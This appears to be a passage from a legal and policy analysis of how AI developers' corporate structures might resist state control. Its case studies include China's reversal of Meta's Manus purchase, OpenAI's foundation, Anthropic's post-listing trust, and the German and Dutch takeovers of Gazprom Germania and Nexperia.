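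Crellin (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle, in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, that Manus's parent company was now a Singapore company and that Manus runs on Western models rather than building its own. Manus therefore had no frontier model weights to take out of China. It had engineers, software, user data and a method of getting other companies' models to work through long tasks.

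On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The deal closed within days.

### The order to unwind the purchase

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with the laws on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, summoned two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing for questioning. After attending the meetings, they learned that they could not leave China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) gives the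 fullest account.

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law". It was unclear how to reverse a sale that had closed four months earlier. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, pointed out that Manus's employees had already joined Meta's AI team and that its investors had already received their money.

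Beijing gave Meta several weeks to restore all the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its systems, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Deleting files does not remove what Meta's engineers learned in the previous five months, and it is hard to see how Chinese officials could check for that knowledge.

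Tencent and two other early backers, HSG and ZhenFund, agreed to join Manus's managers in buying the company back from Meta at about the price Meta had paid. Benchmark did not take part, and Tencent was to take over most of Benchmark's stake and become the largest shareholder, though still with a minority holding, according to Financial Times reporting in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. The company also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

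Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September, about four months after the order. In October it raised more than $500 million from Chinese and existing investors at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. A person close to the deal told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that Chinese capital now dominates Manus's ownership. The newspaper's article, *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), also reported that both founders could travel again and that Manus was advertising 17 jobs, all in Beijing.

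China reversed a sale between a Singapore company and an American one and changed who owned the business, but the headquarters stayed overseas. In early December Manus still had an office in Singapore with a little over 100 staff, and was developing a product for the Chinese market (Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026)).

### Which links to China the order relied on

The NDRC acted under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains how they work. They cover direct and indirect foreign investment in China, including the purchase of a Chinese company's shares or assets. In sensitive sectors, including important information technology, a foreign buyer that will gain control must file for review before the deal goes ahead. Control means more than half the shares, or enough influence over the target's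 decisions, staff, finances or technology. If the authorities prohibit a deal that has already closed, they can order the parties to restore the position before the deal.

Meta bought a Singapore company, but the NDRC never said which Chinese company or asset it thought Meta had acquired. Its order is a single sentence without reasons, and according to the law firm O'Melveny, it refers to the Manus "project" rather than to any legal entity. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) notes that the NDRC did not say what the security risk was either.

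Lawyers have suggested several ways to fill the gap. If Butterfly Effect still had a registered company in China, Meta bought that company indirectly and the Measures fairly clearly apply. AFP reported that Butterfly Effect was still registered in China, but the law firm Morgan Lewis says the original Chinese entity had been dissolved.

Another argument, made in CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*, treats the move and the sale as a single transaction in which the company transferred a Chinese AI business abroad and then sold it to a foreign buyer, who thereby acquired Chinese assets in two steps. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* emphasizes the project's origin, since the early research and the core team were in China. This second theory is the broadest, because a state that adopted it could claim a say over a technology for as long as its origin was known, even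 if the company changed its legal home.

Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) adopts the theory of origin with some confidence, saying that the NDRC looked at where engineers developed the technology and how it left the Chinese company. That is a reasonable reading of what happened, but the order does not give this reasoning. Zhou, a partner at a Beijing firm, writes more cautiously about what the authorities "likely" thought.

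Two limits help explain why China did not use export controls, which the commerce ministry had mentioned first in January. According to Morgan Lewis, China's list of controlled technologies had no entry for AI agents or large language models, and export controls cannot undo a completed sale. Zhou nevertheless thinks that some of Manus's algorithms could have needed an export licence. By the summer, according to the Financial Times, Beijing was considering adding AI agents to the list, which suggests that officials saw a gap.

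Morgan Lewis argues that enforcement depends on how many ties to China the parties still have. The NDRC could not have sent officials into Meta's offices in California, but the parties in this case had many such ties. The founders came to Beijing when summoned. Tencent's main business is in China. Meta's apps are blocked there, but Chinese advertisers seeking foreign customers paid the company more than $18 billion in 2024. A founder with no family in China, selling to a buyer with no Chinese revenue, might have ignored the order.

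The example group would be in a worse position with Washington than Manus was with Beijing. Manus had moved its core team and most of its operations before the Chinese government acted. The American developer would still have nearly everything in the United States, so the US government would not need to base its authority on where the company originated.

### Chinese developers bring their parents home

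Many Chinese technology groups have an offshore parent, often in the Cayman Islands, that controls the businesses in China. Investors call this a red-chip structure when the parent owns shares in those businesses rather than controlling them through contracts. The structure made it easier to raise money from American funds and to list on foreign exchanges. It also allowed the owners to sell control of a Chinese business by selling shares in the offshore parent, though nobody designed it to frustrate the Chinese state, which has always had power over the operating companies.

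In 2026 the securities regulator told some of these groups to unwind the structure if they wanted to list in Hong Kong. StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large language models, was among the first to do so. Two sources told Reuters that StepFun thought a Chinese parent more appropriate because it had so much state funding, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* (2026). By May it had dismantled the offshore structure and become a joint stock company, a usual step before a listing (The Standard's *Stepfun, China's AI Six Tigers, finishes new US$2.5b funding round* (2026)).

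The Manus order came too late to have caused this. StepFun finished its conversion in late April, at about the time the order came out, so it must have decided earlier. The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* attributes the regulator's warning partly to Meta's attempt to buy Manus. The purchase and the review may well have pushed companies to convert before the order did. Li (2026) reported in *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* that the pressure had spread to more companies by June.

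Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, took longer. In the spring it was still deciding whether it needed to restructure at all. On 13 November the Wall Street Journal reported a plan, which 凤凰网's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) describes:

1. Moonshot stops using its Cayman holding company.
2. It buys back the shares that early investors hold there.
3. The investors put the money into the main operating company in mainland China.

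Investors might still be able to trade in dollars through entities outside the mainland. The company was considering a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, after a funding round that valued it at about $50 billion.

After a change like this, anyone who wants control of Moonshot has to buy into a Chinese company, so the security review clearly applies. The NDRC would not have to explain how a sale in the Caymans counts as investment in China. However, the process takes six to twelve months and may put off foreign investors.

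MiroMind, founded by the Chinese gaming billionaire Chen Tianqiao, has reportedly taken a different course by separating its Chinese work from its foreign work. Such a split doesn't change China's power over the Chinese half. Its power over the foreign half would depend on how much of that half's technology came from China. Morgan Lewis warns that the usual signs of separation, such as blocking Chinese users and moving engineers out, can satisfy American regulators but look to Chinese regulators like an organised removal of technology. A foreign half that had done its own research from the beginning would be in a stronger position than one that received a copy of everything on the day of the split.

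American rules, by contrast, give Chinese developers a reason to move. Since 19 November the US has restricted overseas data centres from supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). A Chinese developer that moves its headquarters may gain access to chips but lose Beijing's permission to sell itself. Gordon suggests that founders may avoid this choice by setting up in Singapore or the United States from the start.

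### Moves out of the United States

There is much less evidence of movement out of the United States. None of the leading American developers appears to have announced that it will move its parent company abroad, even after the Pentagon's threats to Anthropic in February. Redwood Research's reasons for thinking they cannot leave, chiefly the location of the chips, apply to moving a business but do not stop a company from moving its registered seat, which requires legal work and a shareholder vote.

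A developer might still decide that moving isn't worth the vote. The US government would still have power over the parent through its staff, data centres and customers, and would probably still tax it as an American company. The developer could also lose some of its standing as a domestic supplier, since US agencies often treat companies with foreign parents as a security concern. If it moved during a dispute, the government would learn what the developer was afraid of while it could still act.

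### Philip Morris and the timing of a move

A foreign parent can also give a group rights under an investment treaty, in which two countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to pay for what they expropriate. Many of these treaties let investors bring claims before an international tribunal instead of the host country's courts. By adding a parent in a country that has such a treaty with the host country, a group can bring a claim it otherwise could not. Whether the tribunal will hear the claim depends on when the group added the parent.

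In April 2010 the Australian government announced that cigarettes would have to come in plain packets without brand designs. A Swiss company in the Philip Morris group owned the group's Australian business when the plan was announced. In February 2011 the group transferred the business to Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, which four months later gave notice of a claim under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. Parliament passed the packaging law that November.

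The tribunal in *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* dismissed the case in December 2015 without deciding whether plain packaging had broken the treaty. It held that bringing a treaty claim is an abuse of rights if the investor restructured to gain the treaty's protection when a specific dispute was already foreseeable. Under the tribunal's test, a dispute is foreseeable when there is a reasonable prospect that the government will take a measure that could lead to a claim, even if the measure is not certain or already law.

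Philip Morris objected that Australian politics were too unsettled in 2010 for anyone to be sure the law would pass, since the prime minister who announced the law lost office within two months. The tribunal answered that the government's intention had been clear since the announcement. The company also said it had restructured for tax and other business reasons, but the tribunal found that gaining treaty protection was the main purpose, if not the only one.

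A company may move its legal home to gain protection against a government if it does so before the dispute begins. The oil company Mobil put a Dutch holding company above its Venezuelan projects in 2005 and 2006, and Venezuela nationalised them in 2007. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), the tribunal accepted that Mobil had wanted protection against the government and called this legitimate for future disputes. But it refused to let the Dutch company sue over royalty and tax disputes that had begun before the restructuring.

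An essay about nationalisation would probably not make a dispute foreseeable for an American developer, because it threatens no particular measure, but a letter demanding its model by Friday would. If Anthropic had put itself under a foreign parent company in the week after Hegseth's ultimatum, a claim about the measures he had threatened would have been vulnerable under the Philip Morris test. A developer that had never received such a threat would have a better argument, though a bill in Congress with real support could make a dispute foreseeable for the whole industry.

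The United States has no treaty with Ireland that lets investors bring such claims, so the example group's Irish company could not bring one. The US trade agreement with Singapore allows them, but it also lets the US government refuse protection to a Singapore company that Americans control and that does no substantial business there. The developer would therefore need real operations in Singapore before any threat arose. If it won, a tribunal would normally award it money rather than the return of its model.

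## Nonprofit parents, public benefit corporations and foundations

In the example group, whoever takes the Delaware parent's shares gets the votes in every company below it. A developer can prevent this by giving the important votes to a body that has no owners, such as a charity or a trust. A state then cannot gain control by buying shares, but it can still issue orders or try to replace the people who hold the votes.

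OpenAI and Anthropic both have structures of this kind. Their stated aim is to protect a public mission from commercial pressure, so any protection from a government would be a side effect.

### What each form does

A nonprofit parent has no shareholders. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and it controls the business by appointing the business's board. A state that wants to make those appointments has to take over the nonprofit, which would require a court order or a statute.

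A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Delaware also requires them to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This widens what directors may consider but does not change who appoints them. In a dispute with a government, PBC status is mainly useful because directors can turn down a profitable contract with less fear of a shareholder lawsuit.

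Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A government could quickly buy that many and sue, arguing that the directors had given too little weight to national security. It would probably lose, because Delaware law protects informed decisions by directors with no personal stake, unless no sensible person would have made them. A government that bought a majority would have an easier route, because since 2020 a Delaware PBC has normally needed only board approval and a simple majority of the votes to become an ordinary company.

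A purpose trust holds property for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. If it holds voting shares, its trustees must vote them for that purpose.

The protective foundation is a Dutch takeover defense. The company gives a friendly foundation an option to buy a large number of new shares cheaply. If an unwelcome bidder appears, the foundation uses the option, which shrinks the bidder's share of the votes.

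| Form | State buys shares | State issues an order | State replaces the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | Gets profits but no board seats | Little protection | Nonprofit can reverse it, unless the state controls the nonprofit too |
| PBC | No protection | Directors can contest the order with less fear of shareholders | No protection |
| Purpose trust | Gets none of the seats the trust fills | Little protection | Trust can restore its directors, unless the state controls the trustees |
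| Protective foundation | Loses much of its voting power for a time | No protection | Foundation can vote against the state's candidates |

The last column covers cases where the state replaces directors by voting. A conservatorship like Fannie Mae's would bypass voting and leave a nonprofit or a trust with no directors to appoint.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In late 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, explored ending the nonprofit's control. *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) reports that OpenAI dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the nonprofit would own most of the new company.

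When OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has since raised more money, which has probably reduced the Foundation's percentage. The Foundation's control does not depend on the size of its stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

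Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

- The Foundation keeps its power over the company's board.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.
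- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- The Foundation has access to the company's research, intellectual property and models.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a separate memorandum with OpenAI and said that the company had also committed to staying in California.

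The safety condition partly answers an objection that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, had raised with Frazier in May. Hedley argued that OpenAI was legally bound to put the public's interest over profits and that its proposal would end that duty. The duty survives for safety and security, while ordinary PBC balancing applies to the rest of the business.

If the US government bought every share in OpenAI that the Foundation does not own, it would have roughly three-quarters of the company but could not appoint any directors, because the Foundation holds the appointment rights. An order would be more effective, since the government could address it to OpenAI Group, which runs the models, whoever appoints its directors. The safety committee might halt the release of the model the government demanded, but its power to do so rests on a condition agreed with a state official, which a valid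 federal order overrides.

The Foundation's access to the models somewhat resembles the example group's backup in Dublin, because a second legal entity has a claim to use the models. But the Foundation is also American, and it depends on the company's staff to provide the access, which directors installed by a government could delay.

OpenAI has already shown that a board can achieve little without the staff's support. Its nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A government that took over the Foundation would have the same legal power as that board and might meet the same resistance. Unlike OpenAI's directors, however,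 it could press Microsoft not to hire the staff.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the 2025 restructuring did not solve the underlying problem, according to Fortune (2026). He and Idan Reiter compare the AI developers with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to guard its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, and several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever over the decision. Unilever then sold the Israeli business, with the local brand rights, to its Israeli licensee. The independent board sued, a federal judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled. Unilever could sign the contract despite the board's authority over the mission. A government in control of an operating company could bypass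 the body guarding its mission in the same way.

### Anthropic's trust after the stock market listing

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust had five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to prevent them from having any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, whose only important power is to elect directors. The number of directors they could elect was to rise in stages.

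Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A rich buyer could have exploited this weakness. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops, found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation. It concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not then published.

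Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and changed its voting structure for the listing. The seven co-founders received one Class F share, which they hold through a company. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust's one Class T share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neither share carries a right to profits.

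It is less clear how freely the trust can fill its fourth seat. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a republished news report, the trust elects three directors directly and nominates a seventh, who could break ties. Appointing or removing the seventh director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Reuters, in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), confirmed that Anthropic was putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. If this description is right, the trust needs the founders' agreement to choose a majority of the board. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as also letting the founders overrule the trust if they have the support of the employees, who vote on certain matters through another class of shares.

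These details hardly matter for a government that wanted to buy control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* put the company's market value at around $2 trillion after the first day's trading. A government could spend that much on publicly available shares without electing a single director. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company acknowledges in its prospectus that the structure can hinder unwanted mergers, bids for the shares and attempts to remove directors.

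Anthropic's structure might help the government seize control of it, because that control rests on two shares in a Delaware company. A statute that let the government take both shares would give it the whole board without touching the public's investments. Government lawyers would argue that the shares are worth almost nothing because neither has economic rights, although a court might well put a high price on control of a $2 trillion company. Anthropic has made some provision for the trust's share ending up in the wrong hands. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit if that happened. That obligation would also bind the government's directors, but they would decide what benefits the public.

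The founders' Class F share will lapse once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, and shareholders will vote on only one group each year. A buyer would therefore normally need two annual elections to replace most of the directors that shareholders elect.

The trust has no direct part in a dispute like the one with the Pentagon. It does not negotiate contracts or answer government orders, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend "to either business or political pressure". The founders' votes make it hard for investors to punish him for keeping that promise, but they do not stop a government from punishing the company, as happened with the supply-chain designations.

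One of the trust's powers could directly affect ring-fencing. Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model, and the trust could then ask its directors to stop the transfer. If a similar rule applied in the example group, executives could not send the best model to Dublin without advance notice, even to keep it from a government.

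### Whether a charitable mission protects a developer

The best American precedent for a charity resisting a state is *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take over Dartmouth College by increasing its trustees from 12 to 21 and letting the governor appoint the new ones. The old trustees sued Woodward, the college's secretary, who had sided with the state and kept the college's seal and records. The US Supreme Court held that the college's charter was a contract and that the Constitution barred the state from rewriting it.

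The ruling would be less useful to an AI developer because the clause it applied restricts the states, not Congress. Justice Joseph Story also suggested in the case that a state could reserve the right to amend future charters, and states including Delaware have since reserved that right.

A nonprofit must use its assets for its charitable purpose. It cannot hand its property to insiders, and its directors would breach their duties if they gave away a controlling stake in a valuable company because an official asked them to. But these rules restrict only voluntary transfers, and the government can take a nonprofit's property without its consent. For example, the US government took three summer camps along the Delaware River from a Lutheran church body, which asked for about $5.8 million to build equivalent camps elsewhere. In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the Supreme Court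 held that the church, despite its nonprofit status, was entitled only to the camps' market value, which the government had put at $485,400.

The mission may be more useful as a reason to refuse. A director of OpenAI Group who thought a model unsafe could say that the rules forbid weighing the revenue from a government contract against that danger. This is a good answer to a request and a reasonable basis for challenging an order of doubtful validity, such as one for forced retraining, but it fails once a court upholds the order. Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly break the law, even for a charitable purpose. The Delaware judge in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case about a coal company that had disregarded mine-safety rules, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The federal appeals court that upheld one of the designations against Anthropic likewise gave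 no weight to the company's motives.

Unlike ordinary companies, charities also answer to state attorneys general, who supervise them and can ask a court to stop a transaction or remove directors who betray the charity's purpose. In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled the chocolate maker Hershey, with about 77 per cent of the votes, put the company up for sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained a court order against a sale, arguing that it would harm the local community. The trust turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley. Two state officials similarly obtained a say over OpenAI's structure that they would not have had if it had started as an ordinary company. Frazier regards this as a flaw and would prefer Congress to approve the structures of leading AI developers.

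However, these officials work for the states, and a president cannot give them orders. California's attorney general might oppose a federal takeover of OpenAI and argue in court that it would harm the charity. But the federal government could threaten the charity's tax exemption. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court let the IRS withdraw a university's tax exemption because its racial discrimination violated established public policy. Applying that ruling to a charity contesting a defence order would be a considerable stretch, but the threat alone could be expensive.

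A broad mission can also help the government. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A government could claim that its own project qualified, and OpenAI's directors would have to decide whether they believed it. They would be in a much stronger position to refuse if they had a rule against cooperation.

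A charitable mission shields a developer from buyers and gives its directors some protection while they litigate. But it gives them no final right to refuse government control, and it subjects the developer to outside supervision.

### KPN's foundation and América Móvil

In August 2013 the Mexican telecoms group América Móvil, which already owned nearly 30 per cent of the Dutch phone company KPN, announced a bid for the rest at €2.40 a share. KPN had a protective foundation with an option to buy preference shares. On 29 August the foundation exercised the option, paying about €250 million, and received just under half of the votes.

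Suppose a company has 100 shares and the bidder owns 30. If the foundation buys 99 new shares, the bidder has 30 votes out of 199, or 15 per cent. A bidder that owned 60 shares would drop from a majority to 30 per cent. The new shares can cost far less than the market price, because the foundation wants votes rather than profits.

The foundation objected that América Móvil had announced its bid without first reaching an agreement with KPN, and said it was protecting the interests of customers, employees and Dutch society as well as shareholders. América Móvil withdrew in October, after talks failed. KPN cancelled the preference shares in January 2014. Dutch courts expect such a defence to be proportionate and temporary, so it can give a company time to negotiate or find alternatives but cannot keep it independent permanently.

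The device also works for a company run from the United States. The drugmaker Mylan moved its legal home to the Netherlands in early 2015. That July, its foundation used a similar option against a bid by the Israeli firm Teva, which gave up within days.

A government that tried to buy control of a developer on the stock market would meet the same obstacle. But when KPN's foundation blocked a foreign bid for the country's main telephone network, Dutch ministers were uneasy about the takeover too. The state had given up its golden share in KPN years earlier and had no clear power to block the bid itself. Parliament later gave ministers that power over telecoms companies, in a law that took effect in 2020. The case is therefore good evidence that a foundation can stop a buyer, but not that it can defy the government of the country where it sits. That government could order the foundation's directors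 not to use the option or pass a law cancelling the shares.

### Yandex's foundation and the creation of Nebius

Yandex used a foundation for almost the opposite purpose. The search company had a Dutch parent listed on the Nasdaq, but nearly all its business was in Russia. In 2019 a member of the Russian parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20 per cent, and Yandex's shares fell sharply. That November the company announced that, as a compromise, it would set up a Public Interest Foundation with a board that included Yandex managers and representatives of Russian universities and business organisations.

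The foundation received a special share that let it veto any purchase that would raise one holder's stake to 10 per cent or more of the company. It could also name two of the Dutch parent's 12 directors. Those two could block transfers of key intellectual property or Russian users' personal data to foreigners. In some circumstances the foundation could temporarily replace the head of the Russian operating company. After Yandex announced these terms, the member of parliament withdrew his bill.

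The Russian state therefore got much of what it wanted without owning the company. The Dutch parent could still vote its shares in the Russian business, but it could no longer transfer the core technology abroad without consent from people Moscow could pressure. The equivalent in the example group would be an American foundation with a veto over assigning models to Dublin.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the combined company unworkable. The Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares, and the Dutch parent decided to leave Russia. In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell the Russian business, which had brought in more than 95 per cent of the group's revenue, to Russian managers and investors. The price was 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion, in cash and the parent's own shares. Russian rules required sellers from countries the government called unfriendly to accept a discount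 of at least half the market value. The sale closed that July.

The search engine and the Yandex brand went to the buyers. The Dutch parent kept four young businesses, including an AI cloud service and a self-driving car unit, along with a data centre in Finland and about 1,300 staff. It renamed itself Nebius and returned to trading on the Nasdaq in October 2024. In September 2025 Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion contract to use its computing power.

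It is hard to say how much the foundation's veto contributed to this result. The sale needed the Russian government's approval anyway, and the servers, customers and most of the engineers were in Russia. The veto was one of several obstacles to taking the main business abroad, and probably not the largest. Nebius succeeded with what was already outside Russia or could leave, mainly experienced engineers, a working data centre and access to Western investors. The example group's Irish company has a better claim to the models than Nebius had to Yandex's search engine, but it lacks the engineers and the data centre.

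## Two companies taken over by a state: Gazprom Germania and Nexperia

In April 2022 Germany took control of the gas company Gazprom Germania. In the autumn of 2025 a Dutch minister and a Dutch court took control of the chipmaker Nexperia away from its Chinese owner. Gazprom Germania depended on Russian gas and Nexperia on a factory in China, and the Russian and Chinese governments opposed the respective takeovers. These cases are the best recent tests of hollow control, because the new managers had legal authority over the whole company but could not control everything it needed.

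### Gazprom's attempt to liquidate its German subsidiary

Gazprom Germania held the European storage, pipeline and trading businesses of Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company. It controlled 28 per cent of Germany's gas storage capacity and owned just under half of a firm with more than 3,000 kilometres of pipelines, according to *Germany* (2022), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Gazprom Germania also owned Wingas, a trader with about a fifth of the German market.

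A month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom moved the company out of its own group. The law firm Raue set out the steps in *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?* (2022):

1. On 25 March Gazprom's export arm transferred all the shares in Gazprom Germania to another company in St Petersburg.
2. On 31 March a firm called Palmary received 0.1 per cent of the St Petersburg company. That company held the other 99.9 per cent of its own shares, which carried no votes, so Palmary controlled everything with its 0.1 per cent.
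3. On 1 April the St Petersburg company ordered the German managers to liquidate Gazprom Germania.

German officials did not know who was behind Palmary. As a non-EU buyer of critical infrastructure, it needed the economy ministry's approval, but it had not even reported the purchase. On 4 April the ministry declared the acquisition provisionally invalid and the liquidation order unlawful (BMWK 2022). It made the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, trustee of Gazprom Germania, with all the shareholders' votes. The regulator could replace the managers, give them instructions and refuse to let them dispose of assets. Raue concluded that it had every power of a sole owner except the right to the profits.

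Gazprom's restructuring delayed the German government by three days at most. It may even have helped the government, because the unreported transfer gave the ministry its legal grounds for intervening.

### Russia's sanctions and the cost of replacement gas

The trustee's votes gave it no power over Gazprom, which sold gas to Gazprom Germania's trading companies under long-term contracts at favourable prices. The day after the takeover, Raue warned that these contracts might let Gazprom's export arm terminate them, and that the share transfer was presumably still valid under Russian law.

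Russia instead used a decree on 11 May to ban Russian companies from doing business with Gazprom Germania and 29 of its subsidiaries, according to Natural Gas World's *Russia slaps sanctions on Gazprom's German unit, Yamal-Europe owner*. The Kremlin's spokesman said the listed firms could take no part in supplying Russian gas.

The immediate loss of gas was small. Interfax (2022) reported that Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, told parliament that deliveries had fallen by 10 million cubic metres a day and that other sources could make up the difference. Table.Media's *Gazprom* (2022) put the shortfall at 3 per cent of Russian supplies for the rest of the year.

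The price of replacement gas did more damage. Ten million cubic metres of gas contain roughly 105,000 megawatt-hours. If replacement gas cost €50 more per megawatt-hour than gas under the old contracts, for example, the company would lose about €5 million a day. OSW reported that market prices were many times higher than the contract prices. At the end of August, Gazprom stopped sending gas to Germany.

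In November, BMWK (2022) explained that banks and trading partners had also been leaving because they could not tell who owned the company. The state bank KfW had agreed in June to lend it up to €10 billion. The limit eventually rose to €13.8 billion, more than six times the company's 2020 equity of €2.2 billion.

On 14 November the government nationalised the company, by then renamed SEFE. It reduced the share capital to zero, which removed the Russian shareholder, and a new federal holding company paid in about €226 million. The law provided for compensation at the shares' market value, but the company's losses exceeded its equity by more than €2 billion, so OSW expected Gazprom to receive little or nothing. Gazprom let the deadline for a legal challenge pass, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*.

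In December the European Commission let Germany convert €6.3 billion of the loan into equity. In return, Germany promised to cut its stake to no more than 25 per cent plus one share by the end of 2028, and SEFE had to sell its businesses in Switzerland, Hungary and several other countries (OSW's *The EC conditionally approves state aid to Uniper and SEFE* (2023)). Germany put €13.8 billion at risk but did not lose that amount outright, because SEFE could repay its loan and Germany could sell its shares.

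The company's assets went different ways:

- **The legal order** gave Germany the votes, the managers, the German storage sites and the contracts with customers. It also brought the foreign subsidiaries, including those that SEFE later had to sell. Votes seem to have been enough where no local government objected.
- **Supply** decided what happened to the gas and the favourable prices. Both stayed with Gazprom.
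- **Confidence in the owner** decided whether banks and trading partners stayed. The trusteeship alone did not reassure them, so Germany had to provide money and then change the ownership.

Germany wanted to keep gas flowing to homes and factories, and it succeeded. Its control was limited only in that it had to buy, at a very high price, what the company used to get from its parent.

### The Dutch minister and the Enterprise Chamber

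Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and makes simple chips, such as transistors, in bulk for cars, phones and solar panels. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech holds the shares through Yuching, a Hong Kong company.

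The main Dutch company, Nexperia B.V., owned the Chinese subsidiaries and the patents and trademarks that the whole group used. But about 70 per cent of shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that tests and packages chips (Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026)). The plant relied on the rest of the group for many of its wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips.

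On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that let him block company decisions. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), he accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign entity of his own. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that Zhang, who also founded Wingtech, denies the allegations and has demanded €8 billion from the Dutch government. The minister invoked the act a day after the United States extended its export restrictions on Wingtech to Wingtech's majority-owned companies, but the Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

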